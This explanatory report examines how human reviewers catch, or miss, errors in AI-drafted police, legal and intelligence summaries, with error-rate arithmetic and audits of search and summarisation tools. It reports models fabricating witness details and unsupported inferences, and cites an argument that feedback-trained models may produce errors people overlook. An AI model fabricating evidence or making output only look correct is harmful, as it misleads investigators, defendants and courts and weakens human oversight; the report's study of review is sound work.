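# Human review of AI-written investigative summaries: when reviewers catch the model's errors

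## What language models do in an investigation and what reviewers are asked to check

In human review of AI-written investigative summaries, a person checks a text that a language model has drafted from case records before anyone relies on it. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Police officers, lawyers, journalists and intelligence analysts use these models to search collections too large to read and to draft summaries, witness statements and reports from them. The usual safeguard is a person who reads, corrects and signs the draft. How well this safeguard works depends on the reviewer's attention and, more fundamentally, on what the reviewer can compare the draft with.

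In this report, the source record is the original footage, interview recording, message or document. The draft is the text a model produces before a person edits or approves it. A claim is one statement in a draft that somebody could check on its own against the source record. "The van was white" is a claim, and a two-page witness statement may contain dozens.

### The range of tasks

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks that forces in England and Wales could give to a language model within five years. Trials of several have already begun. One task, in community policing, is answering officers' questions about policy and codes of practice. Five are in intelligence work: summarising written reports, summarising charts, summarising video, searching video for a described person or object, and redacting. Eight are in investigation,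 where a model could transcribe a witness interview, translate the transcript, suggest questions, write the witness statement in chronological order, pick out key words, find where statements corroborate each other, list the elements of the offence that a statement does not yet cover, and fill in a risk-assessment form. The last task is writing the police report that summarises a case for the charging decision.

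Calder and colleagues linked 17 risks to these tasks. Seven concern the output: missing or added content, inaccuracy, out-of-date material, unsuitable style, misread dialect, social bias, and accumulated intermediate drafts. Three concern the input: badly worded instructions, deliberate attacks through the instructions, and leaks of sensitive data. Two concern evaluation, since nobody has settled what a correct summary is or how to test for one. The other five concern engineering: unreliable tools, unrecorded versions and settings, suppliers that stop responding, tools that feed output to one another, and a shortage of expert witnesses who could explain the technology in court.

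A reviewer who compares a draft with the source record can catch only some of the problems a model can introduce. For instance, a model may produce almost identical statements for two officers who describe the same incident. A defence barrister can then suggest that the officers colluded, even if every claim in both statements is true.

AI is already in wide use. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) counted 58 AI tools in use, on trial or in development in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*. Of these, 26% generate content, and the researchers found little evaluation of them. The count is based on public information and 16 interviews, so the true number is probably higher. In June 2026 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, announced in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* that up to ten police forces would pilot tools that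 triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence. It plans to extend them to every force in 2027.

Officers also use general-purpose assistants. In May 2025, Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Microsoft Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data (IOPC, 2026). The IOPC, the police complaints body for England and Wales, is investigating allegations that a detective entered case data anyway.

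### Four kinds of error in one interview

In an invented case, somebody has stolen stock from a warehouse, and an employee tells the police: "I locked up at nine. I went back for my phone about half past and there was a white van at the loading door. I didn't see who was in it. Gary told me next day he'd lent his keys to somebody. I'd had a couple of glasses of wine, mind." A model's draft of her statement could go wrong in four ways.

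| Error | Meaning | In the draft | In the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (often called a hallucination) | A claim with no basis in the source record | "The driver was a man of about thirty." | She saw nobody in the van |
| Distortion | A claim that has a basis in the source record but misstates it | "The witness had lent her keys to somebody." | Gary had lent his |
| Omission | Relevant material that the search failed to return or the summary left out | No mention of the wine | She had been drinking |
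| Unsupported inference | A conclusion that stands as fact although the source record does not establish it | "The thieves let themselves in with Gary's keys." | Nothing about how anyone got in |

Calder and colleagues report a real error similar to the invented driver. When Hertfordshire police piloted a drafting tool called ADA, it produced a statement that described a woman as of average height with brown hair, though nobody had described her in the interview.

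How a reviewer looks for an error depends on the kind of error. To find a fabrication or a distortion, the reviewer checks a claim in the draft against the source record. To find an omission, the reviewer has to go through the source record and look for what the draft leaves out. With an unsupported inference, the individual facts may all be correct: there was a van, Gary did lend his keys, and the stock did go missing. The error is in the step from those facts to the conclusion, so a reviewer who checks facts one by one can miss it.

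### From the recording to the signed report

The warehouse file begins as audio from the interview room and the first officer's body camera. Speech-recognition software turns it into text, and some of the mistakes are easy to see. In *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, Senthil and Fokoué (2026) tried a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on a test set of only six body-camera recordings. "On North Ammon Road headed south" came out as "on Am south", which is clearly not a sentence.

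Fluent mistakes are worse because they are harder to notice. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, with more of it in recordings that had long pauses. *HalluAudio* (2026), a set of tests for models that take sound as input, includes a recording with no intelligible speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what the speaker was saying and produced the answer "She asked if I had seen the movie." This is one chosen example, so it doesn't give an error rate. A line like it in the warehouse transcript would look the same as every other line, and a reviewer would have to play the recording to find the mistake.

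The same holds for words attributed to the wrong speaker. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) ran four chains of models on 27 published recordings from British police body cameras. The best chain, which was their own, got 5.7% of the words wrong, but it missed 27.7% of utterances or gave them the wrong speaker. Their measure distinguished only between officers, members of the public and others, so a transcript that attributed a suspect's words to a bystander would have counted as correct. The recordings came mostly from news outlets and lean towards violent incidents, so the results ought to be better for an interview with two people in a quiet room, though these figures can't show by how much.

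Next the investigator wants other records that bear on Gary's keys, such as his phone messages, the staff rota and the gate log. The common method for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first searches the collection for passages related to the question, then gives the model both the passages and the question. The model writes an answer from the passages, often with source links, which connect each claim to the passage said to support it. Without retrieval, the model has only its training to draw on, which contains nothing about Gary, so it can only respond that it lacks the information or make up an answer. Giving it the messages to work from reduces how much it makes up.

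A model given retrieved passages still sometimes invents things, because it chooses likely words one after another and the passages only influence that choice. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a fluent answer can contain quotations that occur nowhere in the retrieved documents, so quotation marks in a draft don't prove that anyone used the words. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, errors also arise when passages are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, when they contradict each other, or when they lie in the middle of a long input, where models tend to overlook them. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that a model may follow its training when a passage conflicts with it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented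 Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* that retrieval effectively reduces statements that are false about the world, but that statements unfaithful to the retrieved text remain. Those unfaithful statements are most of the problem in an investigation.

Retrieval can also miss relevant material without any sign that it has done so. If Gary named the borrower in slang that the search did not match, the answer will omit the name and nothing on the page will show the gap. The Home Office's June release describes a kidnapping case in which AI went through 800 hours of footage in three hours. No colleague will watch all 800 hours to see what it missed. Calder and colleagues argue that where nobody could have searched by hand in time, some relevant frames are better than none. That is true when looking for leads, but an empty search result is still not evidence that nothing was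 there.

In extraction, a model turns passages into timeline entries. This can remove a witness's doubt, as when "about half past nine" becomes 21:30. When Mustafa and Husain had their systems list events from the footage, an automated judge found no support in the recording for 13.6% of the events from the best system and 29.5% from the worst. The judge's labels had matched human labels on 96 of 100 test events. Every event had a start and end time, so a reviewer could go straight to that part of the video. Without those times, a reviewer couldn't tell from the timeline which entries were supported.

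Every summary leaves things out, so the reviewer has to judge whether the missing material was relevant, with no reference answer to check that judgement against. Some omissions result from how companies build the models. Calder and colleagues warn that safeguards against offensive language may remove a profanity, and in an assault case the exact words may be part of proving the offence.

The model may write the report from facts that an officer types in, from an interview that the system conducts with the officer, or from uploaded body-camera recordings, as Axon's Draft One does. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes these variants and a Carnegie Mellon University test of three kinds of generative AI. In one assault case, the input recorded that the victim was not taken to a medical facility but gave no reason. The generated report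 said that the victim refused transport. The model made an unsupported inference, supplying a reason where one would be expected. A prosecutor might well draw conclusions from the supposed refusal about how badly the victim was hurt.

By this point each tool has worked from the output of the one before. If the transcription software invented a line and the summary repeats it, a careful reviewer who compares the summary with the transcript will find that they match. Calder and colleagues add that people later in the chain may not know that the tools were chained, especially when the chain crosses from one organisation to another. A check against the previous text in the chain is therefore weaker than a check against the source record, even when both are recorded with the same tick on a form.

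In the last step, the officer reviews the draft, makes changes and signs it, and the text becomes the officer's own account. Ferguson (2025) observes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it shapes charging, pretrial detention and plea bargaining in the United States. In England and Wales, 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea, according to Ministry of Justice figures cited by Calder and colleagues. No witness is cross-examined on the text in those cases, so an error left in after approval can reach the sentencing hearing.

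### The same task outside the police

Lawyers in litigation face the problem when they search for legal authorities. *SoK* reviews studies in which retrieval-based legal research tools hallucinated at rates of up to 33%, contrary to their vendors' claims. But lawyers can usually open the judgment and read it. Journalists can also read the source where the records are public, as in a California project that applies language models to released police files.

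In open-source intelligence, which uses publicly or commercially available information, the size of the hallucination risk is mostly unknown. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one had measured it end to end in an open-source intelligence system. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

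The average fraud case contains over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's July 2026 release *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. A bank employee who drafts a suspicious-activity report with a model's help works with fewer records but also has to check claims about who paid whom, when, and how much. The employee can check those claims against the ledger, but the ledger doesn't establish whether the pattern of payments is suspicious, and that is where an unsupported inference would do harm.

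### Four reviewers and what each can compare

An officer who was present can check the draft against memory and footage. Memory is quick and good for catching gross errors. The Federation of American Scientists relates that prosecutors in King County, Washington, complained of an AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene, an error that anyone who had been there could have caught. Memory is less reliable for exact words and the order of events, and reading a fluent draft first may influence it. Footage can settle many of these points if the reviewer takes the time to watch it. Neither memory nor footage helps with Gary's phone messages, which the officer at the warehouse never saw.

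A supervisor often has only the text, which is enough to spot a garbled street name, two conflicting times, or a missing element of the offence. The supervisor will not catch the driver "of about thirty", because the description is plausible and agrees with everything around it. Formal access to the footage does not change this much. Mustafa and Husain note that in a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video, but officers reported that prosecutors and secondary investigators were often unable to view it.

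The analyst is the reviewer best placed to find what a search missed, because the analyst has the whole collection and can search again with different terms or read a sample of the material the search did not return. Palmieri and colleagues recommend leaving verification to analysts for now. They also found that research has concentrated on collecting and analysing material and has largely neglected verification, so their recommendation rests more on caution than on evidence that analysts verify well.

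Prosecutors and defence lawyers see what reaches them through disclosure. Stone King's *Modernising disclosure in criminal cases*, a law firm's note, explains that the prosecution in England and Wales must give the defence any material that could support the defendant's case or undermine its own. Calder and colleagues hold that if a model invents evidence and the officer deletes it, the earlier draft still belongs on the schedule of unused material, the list from which the defence learns what else the police have. The defence may then use the deleted error to cast doubt on the witness.

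Officers now write the schedule's summaries of every file that could be relevant, but the Home Office plans to pilot tools that generate summaries of digital material. If defence lawyers used those generated summaries to decide which files to request, they would be relying on the model to describe the evidence that might reveal the model's own mistakes.

All four can also fail to make a comparison they are able to make. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine reports, or fails to report, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a supervisor who has the interview recording might approve the summary's description of the driver as about thirty because the rest of the page was right. A supervisor might also conclude that the witness was sober because the summary doesn't mention drinking.

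The remedy depends on whether supervisors lack the recording or have it but never open it. Training will not help those who lack it. Source links can help with both problems because they put the evidence one click away, but Mustafa and Husain caution that a link can also make a wrong claim look already checked. They did not measure how reviewers behave.

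## Why some errors survive review: the arithmetic of checking

A supervisor who opens the recording can still leave errors in the draft, because few supervisors have time to check every claim and nobody recognises every wrong one. An error still present after review is a residual error. The number to expect depends on four quantities:

expected residual errors = n × e × (1 − c × d)

The draft contains n claims, and the error rate, e, is the share of them that are wrong before review. Checking coverage, c, is the share of claims that the reviewer checks against the source record. The detection rate, d, is the share of checked errors that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The draft starts with n × e errors, and the reviewer catches a share c × d of them.

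Suppose the warehouse employee's statement contains 40 claims, 5% of them are wrong, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the wrong claims they check. These are round numbers for illustration, because measured rates vary widely between tools and tasks.

| Claims checked | Expected residual errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | about 87% |
| A quarter | 1.6 | about 80% |
| All | 0.4 | about 33% |

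The last column is calculated from the chance that a claim is still wrong after review, which is e × (1 − c × d). With no check, this is 5%, so the chance that all 40 claims are right is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%.

A reviewer who checks a quarter of the claims removes a fifth of the errors, and the statement very likely still contains an error. Checking every claim helps much more, but one statement in three still has an error.

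In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the same kind of formula to whole institutions and points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. For example, two police stations might each log an average of 0.4 corrections per 40-claim statement, with reviewers at both catching 80% of the errors in the claims they check. At the first, 5% of claims are wrong and reviewers check a quarter of them, so 1.6 errors remain per statement. At the second, 1.25% of claims are wrong and reviewers check them all, so 0.1 remain. The first station's statements contain sixteen times as many remaining errors, even though both stations log the same average number of corrections. A count of corrections is therefore a poor measure of how well review works without a record of how many claims the reviewers checked.

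The formula also assumes that every error a reviewer notices gets corrected. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose output contained some deliberate mistakes. They agreed with the mistaken outputs noticeably less than with the correct ones, yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, against 17% where it was right. The gap between noticing and correcting is probably smaller for police statements, because an officer who spots a wrong line can delete it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the US food-assistance programme, gives noticing and correcting separate success rates of 80%, so 64% of errors are corrected. With those rates, a full check of the 40-claim statement would leave about 0.7 errors instead of 0.4.

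### When errors are not independent

The percentages in the table assume that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others, but real errors often occur together. If transcription software attributes part of the interview to the wrong speaker, several claims go wrong at once. Suppose the 40 claims fall into ten groups of four, and each group has a 5% chance of being entirely wrong. The average before review is still 2.0 errors per statement, but 60% of statements have no errors and the rest have at least four. This clustering partly helps reviewers, because one who catches an error in a group has a reason to check the claims around it.

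The average changes if the claims the reviewer picks are more or less likely to be wrong than the others. Checking the quarter of the claims that look odd might cover half of the errors and leave an average of 1.2, while checking the quarter that are easiest to look up might cover none and leave all 2.0.

Detection also depends on the error. In *EduPanel*, experts detected 29% of planted mistakes that were off by two points on the rating scale, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Putting a man of thirty in an empty driver's seat is a bigger mistake than changing "about half past nine" to 21:30, but a single value of d does not distinguish between them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that models may tend to make errors people overlook, because developers train them on human feedback, which rewards output that looks correct to people. This is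 more a prediction than a measurement, and it concerns AI-written research. If it also holds for police drafts, a detection rate measured on obvious mistakes will overstate how often reviewers catch the model's errors.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers miss different things. If each independently catches 80% of errors and checks everything, the expected number of remaining errors falls from 0.4 to 0.08. If both overlook the same errors, as they will when the errors come from a faulty transcript they both rely on, the number stays at 0.4. *Errors in visual search* examined this question with people looking for targets in images. When the targets were clearly visible, misses were almost entirely random, so a second look should catch many of them. When targets were hard to see, people more often missed the same ones each time.

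### Relevant documents the search missed

The formula covers only the claims the statement makes. Even if a reviewer checked all 40 claims perfectly and brought the expected number of residual errors to zero, the statement could still leave out the wine. The SNAP simulation has the same limit, because raising the software's detection rate to 100% doesn't reduce the types of error that the software cannot detect.

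A reviewer can find omissions from a summary of a single interview by playing the whole recording, but for a large collection of documents, someone has to estimate omissions from a sample. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search returned. Elusion is the share of the documents the search did not return that are relevant.

Suppose a search of a fraud file returns 800 relevant documents and leaves 100,000 others unreturned. An analyst reads a random sample of 1,500 unreturned documents and finds that 3 are relevant. Estimated elusion is 3 in 1,500, or 0.2%, which suggests the search missed about 200 relevant documents. Estimated recall is then 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

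Another random sample could easily have contained one relevant document or six instead of three. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or about 40 to 580 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 95%. To narrow that range to about 75% to 85%, the analyst would have to read around 20,000 of the unreturned documents.

Litigation lawyers have often used a sample of 2,399 documents for this purpose. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that this is enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and describes the profession's attachment to the number as an "odd fixation". Two percentage points is a wide margin here, because 2% of 100,000 documents is 2,000, more than twice as many as the search returned. The interval for elusion in the fraud example is much narrower, about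 half a percentage point from end to end, yet recall is still uncertain by 37 points.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to sample fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a document they missed. If the search missed 200 documents, a sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and the analyst could then report an estimated recall of 100%. Reporting the confidence interval removes most of this advantage, because a small sample gives a very wide interval.

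For disclosure, the lower end of the interval matters most, because the defence wants to know how much the police might have missed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) uses a one-sided bound, which puts all of the uncertainty on that side. With this bound, the analyst in the fraud example could say with 95% confidence that recall is at least about 61%.

All of these figures are valid only if the analyst recognises the relevant documents in the sample. An analyst who doesn't know Gary's slang will count his message as irrelevant, and the estimate of recall will be too high.

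### A sample with no errors in it

Suppose a force pilots a drafting tool, checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, all 60 claims would be correct 4.6% of the time (0.95^60), which is only just rare enough to rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When a sample of n claims contains no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. For 60 claims this is 5%, the same rate that produced two errors in the warehouse statement. To bring the limit down to 1%, the force would need to check 300 claims and find no errors.

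The rule also assumes perfect detection. If the people checking the sample recognise only 80% of errors, 60 clean claims count as only about 48, and the limit rises to a little over 6%. Errors also cluster, so 60 claims from two statements are weaker evidence than one claim from each of 60 statements.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. A better model would then lower the detection rate d as well as the error rate e, which we have so far treated as separate. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

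People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments that found it with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

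*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. The increase in the evidence they wanted was large on average, but larger studies found smaller increases, so publication bias may have inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention.

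If reviewers of drafts behave in the same way, better models will reduce errors by less than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 2.5%, but reviewers who check every claim now catch 60% of the errors instead of 80%. The expected number of errors left in a statement with 40 claims is 40 × 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.4. The old model gave the same result (40 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.4), so the force's finished statements are no more accurate than before.

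Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but a large enough drop in the model's error rate still leaves fewer errors after review. At an error rate of 1%, the statement has only 0.4 errors on average before anyone checks it, so it could not do worse than the old system even if the reviewer caught nothing. In the data from Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 35 targets per thousand images when targets were common and about 3 when they were rare, even though the miss rate was four times as high for rare targets.

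Part of the effect probably won't carry over to text. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them reverse their previous answer. As the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 10% to 2%, people without that option missed 10%, 19% and 31% of targets, while those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Participants took less than three seconds per image on average, and many of the misses were evidently slips by people who had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key too quickly. A supervisor reviewing a two-page statement works more slowly and can go back to an earlier line.

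Caruso and colleagues found that the tendency to miss rare targets is stronger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, which supervisors rarely do. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Two experiments with written material had opposite results. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people saw news feeds made up mostly of true headlines or mostly of false ones, and they made more and faster errors on whichever kind was rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who has read thirty correct claims may accept an incorrect thirty-first. But in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants judged 240 proposals for scientific studies, and as unethical proposals became rarer, they became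 more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

The difference may lie in the kind of judgement. A proposal can be more or less ethical, and the record can give more or less support to the claim that the thieves used Gary's keys. Reviewers might therefore become stricter about unsupported inferences as models improve, while still accepting a wrong time or name. This is a guess, because neither experiment asked anyone to compare a claim with a source record. Measuring d for that task requires experiments with errors planted in drafts.

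Rare errors may reduce how much reviewers check more than how well they spot errors in what they check. If 1% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who carefully checks all 40 claims in each statement finds an error in fewer than one statement in three, so most careful reviews find nothing. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) build on work by Bastani and Cachon to prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. Police supervisors don't earn a bonus per correct claim, and the proof rests on an assumption that workers are rational, not on observations of real ones. But supervisors have other work, and it is easy for them to skip checks that almost never find an error.

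*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried two obvious remedies for missed rare targets in visual search, pairing searchers and forcing slower responses, and neither raised detection. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback did raise detection, but also increased false alarms. That improvement in detection is one argument for planting errors in drafts.

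### When checking takes as long as writing

Coverage also depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose checking a claim takes one minute, so a 40-claim statement takes 40 minutes. A supervisor who receives twelve statements a day would need eight hours to check them all. If the supervisor has two hours, coverage cannot exceed 25%, whatever the force's policy requires, and statements go out with an average of 1.6 errors each.

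Naito expresses this constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the review time per item, and C is the reviewers' available time. Naito has not calibrated it with real review times, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

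The time needed for a full check also decides whether the model saves any work. Let W be the minutes it takes to write the summary by hand, F the minutes it takes to generate, read and correct the draft, and t the minutes it takes to check one claim. Checking every claim takes as long as writing by hand when

n × t + F = W, or t = (W − F) / n

If writing a summary from scratch takes 60 minutes, handling the AI draft takes 10 and the draft contains 40 claims, review saves time only when checking each claim takes less than 75 seconds. A reviewer with good source links who needs 30 seconds per claim finishes in 30 minutes, half the time writing would take. A reviewer who has to search a recording for three minutes per claim needs 130 minutes, so writing the summary would have been faster. If that reviewer stops after an hour, they will have checked about 16 claims and left about 1.4 errors in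 the summary, and a force that measures only time saved will count the skipped checks as a gain.

This calculation leaves out the search for omissions, which requires the reviewer to go through the whole source record. Suppose an interview lasts 45 minutes. An officer who listens to it and then writes the statement in half an hour needs 75 minutes. A reviewer who listens with the draft open, checks claims along the way and spends 10 minutes on corrections needs 55. The model saves 20 minutes. A faster model would save little more, because the reviewer spends 45 of the remaining 55 minutes listening to the interview.

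Reviewing an AI draft and writing a summary without AI can take the same amount of time but differ in accuracy. People who write their own summaries also mishear things and leave things out, so a fair comparison needs the error rates of both methods.

The Home Office's kidnapping case, with its 800 hours of footage, has no practical break-even point. Officers can still check every clip the software returned and play a random sample of the rest. If they play 60 random one-minute clips and see nothing relevant, the search could still have missed up to about 40 hours of relevant footage, by the rule of three.

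## What audits find in model searches and summaries

The 5% error rate in the warehouse statement was an assumption. Researchers measure real error rates by auditing a model, which means comparing its output, before any reviewer corrects it, with the source record or with what people produced on the same task. One audit found that a model got fewer than 1% of facts wrong, and another found errors in 70% of summaries. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first audit counted incorrect facts and the second counted summaries with errors.

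### Searches of legal documents

Much of the evidence on searches comes from US civil litigation, where each side must hand over the documents the other side requests. Lawyers score a search on recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, and precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. A search with low recall misses evidence, and one with low precision returns more irrelevant documents to read.

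In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a comparison of two ways to search 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling, who led the test, describes it in *Results Are In* on the website of Relativity, which makes the software for both methods. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules; a mention of opioids or sales was not enough. In one method, a generative AI tool called aiR labelled every document according to a lawyer's written instructions. In the other, 24 people reviewed documents while older machine-learning software learned from their decisions and put the documents most likely to be relevant first. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents, without seeing the AI's labels, and judged 73 of them relevant.

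aiR had found 64 of the 73, a recall of 88%, and the team had found 47, or 64%. aiR also returned more irrelevant documents, with a precision of 29% against the team's 39%. It needed 18 hours of lawyers' time, and the team needed 1,123. But the 18 hours don't include reading the results. aiR returned 224 of the 1,000 sampled documents, which suggests about 10,000 in the whole collection. An investigator who read them at the team's pace of about 30 an hour would need more than 300 hours.

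Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the two recall figures measure different tasks. Redgrave counted every document that aiR returned, but counted a document from the older software only if a reviewer also judged it relevant. When the same rule is applied to both, aiR no longer has the higher recall.

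| What counts as found | aiR recall | Older software recall |
|---|---|---|
| Redgrave's comparison | 88% (no reviewer) | 64% (with reviewers) |
| Everything the software returned | 88% | 97% |
| Only what reviewers also judged relevant | about 60% | 64% |

The older software reached the 97% by returning 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, which makes the figure less impressive. Of the 26 relevant documents the team missed, reviewers had read about 24 and judged them irrelevant. They would also have rejected many of the relevant documents aiR found, so its recall falls to about 60% when they have the final say. A human check on search results can therefore discard relevant evidence along with the irrelevant documents. These reviewers did not see aiR's explanations for its choices, and the result might differ for reviewers who did.

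Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the outcome, because they favour learning methods they developed. One of these methods roughly matched aiR after training on 2,000 reviewed documents. Everyone involved worked on the same heavily publicised case, which may have been in a language model's training data.

All of these recall figures assume that the expert was right. Of the documents that either the expert or the team called relevant, both called only 32% relevant. Such low agreement is normal for this work. Cormack and Grossman cite agreement of 16% to 35% between professional reviewers, and of 60% to 81% when one expert judged the same documents twice. A recall of 88% therefore means aiR found 88% of what this expert considered relevant on that reading.

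After his blind review, the expert also reconsidered 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and aiR had marked relevant, this time with aiR's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to relevant. In *Gen AI TAR*, an analyst's critique of the study, Cameron calculates that the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron adds that nobody tested whether aiR's explanations could also have led the expert to reverse correct judgements, and that no second expert checked the ten changes. The explanations may have corrected the expert, or their fluency may have persuaded him of something false. The same could happen to an investigator who reads a model's reasons before deciding whether a message matters.

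Cameron also notes that the team's own quality check estimated recall at 100%. The team had sampled the documents set aside unread, as lawyers usually do, so the check could not reveal relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. An elusion estimate for a police search would have the same gap unless the analyst also sampled the documents that officers had read and dismissed.

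aiR was much more precise in a smaller test on a real case. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, used 1,600 documents, mainly emails and attachments, that lawyers had already reviewed for a regulator's subpoena. The tool was then running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the sample between them, reread it and found 559 relevant documents. aiR had returned 554 documents, of which 469 were relevant, so its recall was 84% and its precision 85%. (In a version released before publication, Keeling and colleagues gave recall as 89%.) They report that the original reviewers were about as good at finding relevant documents but raised more false alarms.

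aiR failed to return 90 relevant documents. Only 10 of them were among the 600 documents it firmly rejected, so the other 80 must have been among the 446 on which it gave no firm answer. A reviewer who read those 446 and recognised the relevant ones would have raised recall to 98%, so reading the documents a tool marks as "borderline" can be a better use of time than sampling its rejections.

The 84% recall depended on preparation. The lawyers revised their instructions twice, after trial batches of 50 documents showed that the tool was treating certain industry terms as signs of relevance. Before the test, they also excluded about 6% of files because they had no text, too little text or too much. In a police case, the excluded files might be photographs, scanned notes and long spreadsheets. The recall figure doesn't cover these files, so an investigator would have to search them some other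 way.

A current frontier model did well on an easier search. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written computer code, Claude Opus 5.5 decided from titles and abstracts which papers might qualify. A second person judged 322 of the records without seeing the model's decisions and included 53. The model had excluded 2 of those 53, a miss rate of 3.8%, although with so few papers the true rate could be as high as about 13%. The miss rate for Gary's messages could be much higher, because text messages about stolen stock aren't written to make their subject clear to any reader, as abstracts are.

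Specialist research tools did far worse in a test for journalists. *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) gave five of them four award-winning academic papers and asked for related work. Most of the tools found less than 6% of the papers cited in the originals, and many produced different lists a few days later. A tool could score badly and still be useful, because authors leave out plenty of relevant work. The changing results are a more serious problem, because officers who can't repeat a search can't show the defence how they found a document or why they didn't find another.

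### Summaries checked against the record

CJR also had four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro) summarise transcripts and minutes of local-government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. The testers asked each chatbot for short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500, with three different prompts for each length, and ran every prompt five times. They then compared the results with human-written summaries, looking for missing facts, wrong facts and hallucinations.

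Every chatbot except Gemini wrote short summaries that were better than the human ones, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The chatbots' long summaries contained only about half of the facts in the human versions, and more hallucinations than the short ones. ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable overall, with fewer than 1% of its facts wrong or invented. A reviewer who checked each of its claims would therefore have found very little to correct, even in a long summary that left out half of the facts a person had included.

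CJR's testers judged omissions against a human summary, counting a fact as missing when a person had included it and the chatbot hadn't. A chatbot that chose different but equally important facts would score poorly. People spent three to four hours on each long summary, while the chatbots took about a minute. An officer at the end of a shift might not reach the same human standard.

The length effect matters for investigations because their summaries often need more than 200 words. A short summary of a council meeting can report just the main votes, but a summary of a witness statement has to include details that seem minor at the time, such as two glasses of wine. The chatbots CJR tested did worst on the longer summaries.

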